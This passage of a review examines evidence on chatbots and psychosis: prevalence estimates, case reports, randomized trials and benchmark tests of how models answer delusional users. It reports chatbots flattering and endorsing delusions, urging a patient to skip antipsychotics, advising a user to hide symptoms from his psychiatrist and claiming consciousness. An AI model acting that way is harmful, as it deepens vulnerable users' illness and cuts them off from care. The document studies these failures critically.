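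The subject of the conversation may explain more of it. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. People in distress are more likely to be discussing a relationship than software. Sharma and colleagues also found that possible false beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt, as when Claude called somebody's partner a narcissist. Such a belief could affect a person's decision about whether to repair a relationship, even though it is far less severe than psychosis.

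Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not high-precision estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The first filter also discarded just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Because the researchers looked at one conversation at a time, they would miss a belief that grew over several chats.

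In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the researchers found that people who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average, while those who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it did so less often. A company that relied on complaints would therefore tend to miss the false beliefs and hear about regretted actions, such as sending an embarrassing text message to a former partner.

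### Why the rates can't be compared

The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of all the patients in the study, which happens to be the same percentage that OpenAI flagged among its weekly users.

| Source | Rate | What it is a share of | Period | Who or what identified the cases | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | Researchers reading clinicians' notes | People outside psychiatric care and use that staff never noted |
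| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Patients in mental health care | 40 months | Researchers reading clinicians' notes | The same, and patients without a psychotic disorder |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Active ChatGPT users | One week | Automated detection | Illness that doesn't show in the text |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% | Claude conversations | One week | An AI model's ratings | Beliefs that develop over several chats |

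The two 0.07% figures match by coincidence. The Danish researchers studied people with existing psychiatric problems over almost three years and looked for signs that a chatbot had made anything worse, including eating disorders and compulsions. OpenAI looked at mostly healthy users over one week and counted only signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse.

Converting a weekly rate into a yearly one requires knowing how many people are counted in more than one week. If OpenAI's system flagged the same users every week, the yearly rate would also be 0.07%. If it flagged entirely different users each week, the yearly rate would be 52 times as high, or about 3.6%. The actual figure is somewhere between the two, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the data needed to narrow the range.

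Counting conversations raises a similar problem, because one person can have several. Suppose everyone who used Claude that week had ten conversations. The share of users affected would be 0.48% if each conversation in which a user adopted a false belief came from a different person, but 0.048% if each affected user had ten such conversations.

Bergson and colleagues nevertheless write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures. It is close to one of them, the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but a share of messages is not comparable to a share of patients. OpenAI's estimate for users is about five times theirs. Even a perfect match would have been meaningless, because the populations and periods differ.

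The two hospital studies are the easiest to compare, if the Danish cases are limited to those involving delusions. Those cases account for 11 of 53,974 patients, or 0.020%, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians appear to have recorded a chatbot worsening a delusion in roughly one or two of every 10,000 patients in psychiatric care. The actual rate of harm is probably higher than the recorded rate.

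Hospital notes seldom include a patient's chatbot conversations, and the companies that have those conversations don't have the diagnosis. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Their study could show what chatbots wrote to people who became ill. But because it starts with patients, finding out how many ordinary users become ill would require following a large group of users from before any symptoms appear.

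## Whether the chatbot causes the harm

Counting cases can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. A chatbot causes harm if the person would have stayed well, or been less ill, without it or with different replies. It need not be the only cause. Under the stress-vulnerability model, a few sleepless nights and a flattering chatbot could together bring on an episode that neither would have brought on alone.

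The argument that chatbots cause harm in this sense has four premises:

1. The harm followed the chatbot use.
2. Other causes, such as drugs, lost sleep or an existing illness, do not fully explain it.
3. The replies changed what the user believed and did not merely record it.
4. Without those replies, the outcome would have been milder or would not have happened.

### Which came first

Heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of the illness it seems to cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatry resident Karthik Sarma describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes, though the showers don't cause the mania. Likewise, a person who has begun to feel chosen might write to a chatbot all night because of that feeling.

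Chat logs have dates, so researchers can often check whether the delusion or the chatbot conversation came first. Brooks's conversation about mathematics began with an idle question about pi, which is hard to reconcile with an existing delusion. But a person's mood can start to rise days before they write anything odd, so even a complete log can't rule out an illness that had already begun.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on the chat logs of Ms. A, the 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative. She was a medical professional who understood how language models work. She took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had never been psychotic or manic before.

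Ms. A first used GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Among more mundane requests, she asked whether her brother, who had worked in software and had died three years earlier, had made an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find". Over another sleepless night she gave ChatGPT details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and deluded.

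Ms. A had lost sleep before she ever used ChatGPT. If she used the words "supposed to find" in her question at the time, she also had the idea before ChatGPT encouraged it. But wondering about an idea is different from being convinced of it. The first premise is plausible for her becoming convinced and being admitted to the hospital, but doubtful for her having the idea in the first place.

### What else could explain the illness

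Ms. A's delusions went away in the hospital. She went back to ChatGPT after her discharge, and three months later she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. When a reaction disappears after a patient stops a drug and returns when they take it again, doctors treat that as good evidence that the drug caused it. Ms. A's recovery and relapse are a weaker test of the second premise because four things changed together.

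| | First episode | Recovery | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | Yes | No | Yes, after air travel |
| Methylphenidate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Antipsychotic medication | No | Yes | No |
| Immersive ChatGPT use | Yes | No | Yes |

Ms. A's ChatGPT account had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The relapse therefore suggests that, by then, she could become psychotic without a chatbot agreeing with her. In the first episode, however, the logs show that ChatGPT supplied material for the delusion. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that a retrospective report like this can establish only correlation. She is right that it can't establish whether ChatGPT made Ms. A psychotic, but the logs are much better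 evidence of how ChatGPT influenced Ms. A's beliefs.

Drugs are an even stronger alternative explanation in the case of the British man whom Shah and Morrin treated. At a recreational event, he had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid psilocybin preparation, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative.

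The drugs can explain why he became manic, but not everything that happened next. When he asked ChatGPT what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight and praised him for "checking in". In the emergency department he turned down olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and cited a chatbot's advice. Yet he accepted the drug once he was admitted, so any delay was short. He also stopped taking it during a later hospital stay, when his care plan restricted chatbot use, so he probably had his own reasons for not wanting it. The transcript also contains some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

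In the third case, the psychosis clearly came before the reported chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Six weeks of treatment with paliperidone, another antipsychotic, helped only a little. A peer-support worker then learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot had repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and had encouraged him to skip doses.

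His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection. They also explained how chatbots work and agreed on a plan with him to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, limit his use to short supervised tasks and join a support group. Over about three months his conviction weakened. Because all of this happened together, it isn't clear which change helped him recover. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas say his stability closely tracked his injections, which fits the idea that missed tablets had been the problem. They acknowledge that he might have missed some anyway, because he lacked insight into his illness.

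This is the most convincing of the three cases, although it doesn't show how his psychosis started. Skipping antipsychotic medication is a well-known reason for treatment to fail, so the only uncertainty is how much Noah's advice contributed to his skipping it. In the other two cases, the causal link between the replies and the illness is uncertain.

Many doctors work through the night, many people take methylphenidate, and many people use ChatGPT without becoming psychotic. None of these factors fully explains the illnesses by itself, so pointing out that the other causes are insufficient doesn't defend the second premise. Each factor may have contributed, and three case reports can't show how much.

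### The cluster of cases in mid-2025

A sudden rise in cases after a change to ChatGPT would be better evidence that the chatbot causes the harm, because thousands of users are unlikely to all become more vulnerable in the same month. The dated reports to the Human Line Project cluster between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released both the flattering update to GPT-4o and memory across chats.

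Growth in chatbot use could explain the rise in cases but not the later fall. ChatGPT kept gaining users through the following winter, so cases should have kept rising too if they depended on use alone.

Press coverage probably affected who reported a case more than who had one. Rolling Stone published an article about "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies" on May 4, 2025, and the best-known reports in the New York Times and The Wall Street Journal followed between June and August. Torres, Irwin and Brooks were in difficulty by May, before most of this coverage. Others with similar experiences might not have connected them with a chatbot, or known where to report them, until they read about another case.

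The reporting form may explain the cluster better than either. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* drew on responses collected from August 7, 2025, to February 2, 2026. Among the 84 reports that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months. If people typically wrote in about four months after the trouble began, most of the reported cases would have started between April and early October, almost exactly the period of the cluster, even if the true rate had been constant for years.

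Spiralist posts also point to GPT-4o, since they became common that spring and fell sharply after OpenAI retired the model. They show that GPT-4o affected what people wrote about, but few of the people posting were psychotic. The cluster of reported harms is weak evidence by itself. The effects of the flattering update are also hard to separate from those of memory using these reports, because both arrived in the same month. OpenAI could test for such effects much better by comparing users who received a new feature early with similar users who received it later.

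### Whether the replies change beliefs

A chatbot might simply record a delusion, as a diary would, without changing how it develops. To test this, Ashish Mehta of Stanford and colleagues built a statistical model for *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had been through delusional episodes. An AI model labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not.

They then tried to predict each label from the earlier ones. For a message from the user, the model is

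log-odds of endorsing a delusion = *a* + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂,

where *a* is the user's baseline, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and *z*₂ is that of the user's own. Each delusional message adds to one of the *z* terms, and its contribution then fades at a steady rate. The β values measure the strength of the influence. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. The half-lives below are in turns of whoever is being influenced, and the last column shows the average accumulated influence.

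| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the data significantly worse, which is evidence against the diary explanation. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds that a user would endorse a delusion by a factor of about 1.5 (*e*^0.38), roughly as much as the user's own earlier messages did. The chatbot's earlier messages had a much larger effect on the chatbot itself, raising the odds that it would continue to endorse a delusion by a factor of about three.

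The chatbot's influence on users lasts longer than their influence on the chatbot, as Mehta and colleagues say, but it is still short. Its half-life is 0.81 turns, so a single chatbot message loses more than 90% of its influence within three of the user's turns. The influence lasts over a conversation because the chatbot keeps sending new delusional messages, and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

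The method tests for Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Something else could still drive both. Mania, for example, could lead a user first to ask stranger questions, which draw a delusional reply, and then to write a delusional message of their own. The labels could also inflate the result. The AI model read the three preceding messages along with each one it labeled, so a user who wrote "yes, exactly" after a grandiose reply could count as endorsing a delusion. Some of those users may have been playing along, and the labels don't measure how firmly anyone believed what they wrote. Mehta and colleagues point out that the obvious experiment, exposing people to delusional chatbots at random, would be unethical.

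Researchers can ethically test smaller changes of belief. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,028 British adults, run for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Participants talked to one of five versions of a Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted each version's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the relationship, while the coldest were formal and distant.

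After four weeks, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions believed more strongly that AI is really conscious, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, than people who had talked to the cold versions. They also rated AI 11 points higher for seeming conscious. Because people were assigned to versions at random, existing illness or interest in the subject can't explain these differences. A single conversation had no significant effect on belief in AI consciousness a month later.

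This is the best evidence for the third premise, because belief that the AI was conscious was also the most common theme in the delusional accounts sent to the Human Line Project. The evidence is modest, though, since most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, and a five-point shift in opinion is far from a delusion. The number-puzzle experiment by Batista and Griffiths also supports the premise, but its stakes were even lower.

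### What happens to people assigned to a chatbot

The fourth premise is about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe for one person. Randomized trials come closest because a comparison group shows how similar people fare under different conditions.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 American adults use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

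The differences between the groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text. But the voices led people to spend more time with ChatGPT, about six minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with just over four with text. Adjusting for time excludes any harm from those extra minutes, so it may make the voices look safer than they were.

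In a month-long study by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less. The researchers didn't assign how much time each person spent, so lonelier people may simply have used it more. Loneliness fell slightly across the study as a whole, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, was responsible.

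Kirk and colleagues' trial is better evidence on dependence, because they controlled how the chatbot behaved. People with relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when the week's conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points on 100-point scales. They liked the chatbot less as the weeks went on. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They would expect one more person to show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

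The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional subjects ended up slightly worse on this measure than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Compared with them, the emotional group was no worse off, but the political group had improved. People who had emotional conversations may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

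Half of the participants in the month-long trial used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious, but did not affect mental health. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot came mainly from using it repeatedly, whether or not it remembered anything. Both results are some evidence against memory as an explanation for the 2025 cases, at least for ordinary users. But in a pilot with 119 people, DeepMind's model had escalated the emotional content of some conversations. The researchers changed its instructions to prevent this, so the main trial tested a chatbot without one of the behaviors most likely to do harm.

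Flattery may affect people's other relationships. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot made interacting with people feel harder and less satisfying. If this effect lasts, a person recovering from a breakup could find it harder to go back to friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained use predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. That study had no random assignment, though, and only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey.

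None of these trials set out to recruit people in crisis or at risk of psychosis. The conversations were short. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes, while Torres talked to it for up to 16 hours.

The trials were also far too small to detect new cases of psychosis. At the round figure of 30 first episodes a year per 100,000 adults, the expected number among Kirk and colleagues' participants is

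2,028 × 0.0003 × 28/365 ≈ 0.05.

Even if the chatbot had tripled the risk of psychosis, the expected number of cases in the trial would have been only 0.14. The trial would therefore probably have had no cases whether chatbots raise the risk considerably or not at all.

### Trials in which chatbots reduced symptoms

Some chatbots improve mental health. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot reduced symptoms of all three more than being on a waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Comparisons with a waiting list tend to make a treatment look more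 effective than it is, because people on the list know they are not being treated. Heinz said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, given the range of high-risk situations it might encounter.

Results pooled across trials are more mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools trials of chatbots that deliver a common talking therapy. In ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62), a small to moderate effect. In eight studies with 1,161 participants, they made no significant difference to anxiety.

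These participants were often ill, unlike most of those in the trials of general chatbots, but they were not the people at greatest risk. None of the three groups in the Therabot trial was for people with psychosis or mania. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a two-week trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot with 160 people, excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or had attempted suicide in the past year. These exclusions protect participants, but because of them the trial can't show how the chatbot would affect someone in danger.

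The therapy trials make it hard to argue that chatbots only reflect what users already feel. If conversations with a chatbot can reduce depression, then its replies can affect mental health, and it would be surprising if every effect were good. But the trials don't show that a general chatbot makes anyone worse.

### Starting, worsening and shaping an illness

The evidence that chatbots start psychosis is weak. Of the three patients, Ms. A's case is the best documented on this question, and she had lost sleep and was taking a stimulant. It is plausible that ChatGPT helped bring on her first episode, but she was already at risk. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

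To do better, researchers would need to know how much heavy chatbot use raises the risk. Suppose it multiplies the risk by *R*. Then, of the episodes that occur among heavy users,

share that would not otherwise have occurred = (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*.

If *R* were 1.5, the share would be a third, and the chatbot would probably not have been necessary for any particular patient's illness. If *R* were 3, the share would be two-thirds. No study has measured *R*, so the evidence doesn't support a confident statement either way about Torres or Irwin.

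Chatbots very probably worsen some existing illnesses. The 19-year-old's case suggests one familiar way this can happen, through skipped medication, and the Vanderbilt researchers classed far more of their patients as amplifier cases than as catalyst cases. A chatbot can worsen an illness without endorsing anything false. Sarma describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each answer is suitably reassuring, but the repetition could make her anxiety worse. On emotional dependence, Kirk and colleagues found in a trial that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment, though only mildly in ordinary users. No comparable trial exists for suicide, and one would be hard to run ethically.

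Chatbots almost certainly shape delusions. In Ms. A's logs, the talk of digital resurrection came from ChatGPT, as did the Breakers. Shaping a delusion is not always harmful, since a person who is going to have one will have it about something. The content matters when it affects what the person does. For example, believing that all medicines are poison is more dangerous than believing, equally firmly, that one has solved a mathematics problem.

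The UCSF and Stanford study comparing patients' chat logs with their medical records could help separate these possibilities. The researchers are inviting patients from UCSF's psychiatry clinics to submit their conversations, and UCSF says they hope to find markers in the logs that could predict an acute crisis. If a patient's language changes before their chatbot use increases, that would support Sarma's comparison with the showers. If heavy use comes first, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause, although a breakup or several sleepless nights could still have led to both the heavy use and the change in language. In the fall of 2026 the researchers were still recruiting and had announced no results.

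## Safeguards built into the chatbot

A company can try to break the proposed chain at several links. This table sorts the main safeguards by the link each one is meant to break.

| Safeguard | Link it should break | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting signs of risk | Strain that goes unnoticed | A manic user seems cheerful and productive |
| Declining to endorse a belief | The tailored narrative and its hardening into delusion | The reply discourages one dangerous act but leaves the belief alone |
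| Limiting claims of sentience or love | The bond that makes the story credible | The user feels rejected and moves to another chatbot |
| Interrupting long sessions | The delusional spiral and lost sleep | The user dismisses the reminder |
| Referring the user to human help | Lost reality testing and clinical harm | The user has nobody to call, or doesn't call |

None of these safeguards applies to the search for meaning. This is probably appropriate, since most people who ask a chatbot about the purpose of life come to no harm.

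### What companies have in place

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had expanded access to crisis hotlines in ChatGPT, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and begun moving sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. OpenAI also instructs ChatGPT in its guidelines to support users' real-world relationships and to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

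Trusted Contact followed in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), an adult can name one friend, relative or caregiver as a contact. OpenAI may notify the contact if an automated system and trained reviewers find that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that raises serious concern. The feature is optional, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find it hard to set up. The feature also covers only self-harm, so Irwin's messages about spaceship propulsion would probably not have triggered it.

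OpenAI sends similar alerts to parents of teenagers if their accounts are linked. But Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). In October 2025, Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats.

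Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.5 included how often the model encouraged delusions, and described a marked improvement over the previous generation. Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, focused on catastrophic risks instead.

OpenAI published several measurements of its October 2025 update to GPT-5. The first column of figures below compares the updated model with GPT-4o, and the others compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

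| Type of conversation | Undesired replies, as rated by clinicians | Replies that met OpenAI's guidelines in an automated test | Estimated change in replies that fell short in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% fewer | 92%, up from 27% | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 91%, up from 77% | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% fewer | 97%, up from 50% | About 80% fewer |

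The automated results in the first row look too good next to the clinicians' ratings. Replies that fell short dropped from 73% with the original GPT-5 to 8% with the updated model, a reduction of almost 90%. OpenAI had already said in *Helping people when they need it most* that the original GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The updated model should therefore have beaten GPT-4o by far more than the 39% that clinicians found.

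The results may differ partly because the two tests used different conversations, which OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. The automated test also graded replies by the guidelines OpenAI had used to improve the model, so the model may have scored well because it had learned those guidelines. The clinicians' figures are safer to rely on, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

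Most of these measurements concern emergencies, but a conversation about a breakup seldom starts as one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a broader test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that includes everyday problems such as a difficult relationship (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

### Validating a feeling without endorsing a belief

Suppose a woman's partner left her three weeks ago and she has hardly slept since. She writes that the chatbot has shown her that the breakup happened to free her for a mission to wake other people up. She plans to quit her job on Monday.

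A chatbot that endorses the mission might reply, "It took courage to see that. Losing him cleared the path, and the people you're meant to wake are waiting." This reply is warm and responds to her grief, but it treats the mission as real and gives her a reason to quit.

A dismissive reply might read, "I'm a language model and can't reveal missions. What you describe may be a symptom of mental illness. Please contact a professional." All of this is true, but it ignores the breakup. If the same chatbot was discussing her mission an hour earlier, the sudden change will be hard to understand, and she could easily conclude that the company has silenced the chatbot.

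A sound reply might be: "Losing him sounds awful, and I can see why you'd want it to have happened for a reason. But I don't know of any mission, and I was wrong to write as if you had one. I don't think you should quit your job because of anything I've written. Going this long without proper sleep can make an idea feel certain when it isn't. Is there someone you trust who could come over tonight, and could you see a doctor tomorrow?"

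This reply validates her grief and her wish for a reason without agreeing that there is one. It also corrects the earlier messages, asks her to delay doing something hard to undo, and brings in other people. The admission of error should stay short, because ChatGPT's long confession to Torres gave him a new story to believe.

The reply is an example of what Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy. The psychiatric guidance they review also advises asking how a belief affects the person's life and avoiding blunt confrontation. This guidance is a reasonable model for a chatbot, but it comes from clinicians who can see their patients and meet them again, and the same words may have less effect when a chatbot writes them.

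### Replies to a single message

The simplest test is to send a chatbot one worrying message and rate the reply. Elaine Shen and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry, March 2026). Drawing on a clinical interview for psychosis risk, they wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send, and paired each with a control message of similar length and style but no psychotic content. On August 28 and 29, 2025, they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT, using a new session for each message, and got 474 replies. Clinicians who didn't know which version had written a reply rated it as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

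All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. News reports differ on how much worse because the researchers analyzed their data in two ways. When they analyzed the versions together, the odds of a worse rating for psychotic messages were 25.84 times the odds for control messages in free ChatGPT, and 8.53 times in paid GPT-5. Separate analyses of each version gave odds ratios of 43.37 for free ChatGPT, 14.15 for GPT-4o and 9.08 for paid GPT-5. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) gives the figure of 43, while *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) gives 26.

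Both figures are odds ratios, so they don't mean that a bad reply was 26 or 43 times as likely. If 5% of control messages got a reply that was less than completely appropriate, the odds of such a reply would be about 0.053. Multiplying by 25.84 gives odds of 1.36, or a 58% chance. That is about 12 times as likely, which is still a very large difference.

Amandeep Jutla, the senior researcher, told Dolan that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not differ statistically. The estimates were imprecise, so one model may still have been worse than the other. The result fits OpenAI's own automated test, in which the August version of GPT-5 met the guidelines for severe symptoms only 27% of the time. OpenAI updated the model on October 3, five weeks after Shen and colleagues tested it, so their study can't show whether the update worked.

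In an exploratory analysis, grandiose and disorganized messages drew inappropriate replies more often than messages expressing other delusional ideas. Grandiose messages may be harder for a chatbot to handle because they often sound like good news. A user who has just found a mission may seem to want congratulations, unlike one who is plainly distressed about being followed.

### Replies after a long conversation

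Most of the known cases developed over days or weeks, so testing a chatbot with a single message is of limited use. Nicholls and colleagues tested how a conversation's history changes the chatbot's next reply. In a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, one of them played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and said it was becoming conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

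The researchers then sent five models a new message from Lee, either on its own, after the first 50 turns of this conversation or after all of it. The models treated the earlier replies as their own. The researchers used twelve test messages at all three lengths and four only after the full conversation, which produced 200 replies. Raters scored 195 of them from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviors, such as adding new delusional content, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to other people. The averages were as follows.

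| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (original 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

A longer conversation history made some models less safe and others safer. With the full history instead of none, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12 and Gemini's from 0.90 to 2.08. But the safety scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude went up, because the earlier messages gave them more evidence that Lee was ill. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated his claims as metaphors. After 50 turns, it refused to help him design experiments on reality.

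Gemini often gave Lee protective advice without questioning the simulation. It urged him to keep taking his mood stabilizers because they would help him catalogue glitches. Similarly, a chatbot could tell the woman in the earlier example that she needs to be rested and employed for her mission. Nicholls and colleagues call this harm reduction within the frame. It might get someone through a dangerous night, but they point out that it is fragile, because the argument for staying safe no longer holds if the user decides that the chatbot has misunderstood the rules of the simulation. Gemini also advised Lee not to tell his psychiatrist about his "Awakening", which would have cut him off from treatment.

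The better models occasionally made similar mistakes. With the full history, Claude told Lee, "I'm not saying the awakening isn't real." With no history, it would not give a confident yes or no when he asked whether it loved him. Nicholls and colleagues connect such answers to Anthropic's published principles, which allow Claude to acknowledge uncertainty about whether it is conscious. Such an answer may be an honest one to give a philosopher, but it leaves room for hope when the user has fallen in love with the chatbot.

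One fictional user can't represent everyone, and the researchers generated only one reply for nearly every combination. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the two groups is too large to be explained by chance differences in wording.

*DelusionEval* uses 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the real chatbot conversations of 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. For each user message, Moore and colleagues gave a newer model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. An AI model then checked each reply for 16 behaviors.

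In the original conversations, 86.2% of the replies that researchers checked for delusional behavior showed it, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. This overstates the improvement because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o had probably written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6%, which is still large, is a fairer measure of progress between the two models.

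Other companies' models did worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1% and a version of Grok 4.20 at about 70%. Newer or larger models were not always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 showed romantic and other relationship behaviors in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusional replies, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

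Moore and colleagues also put more of the original conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also gave delusional replies more often with a longer history. This seems to contradict what Nicholls and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 and Claude, but Lee's conversation was shorter and escalated in a clear order, so a good model could recognize the pattern. Real logs are longer and messier, and are a better guide to what happens outside a test. Based on them, long conversations appear to remain a weakness even in improved models.

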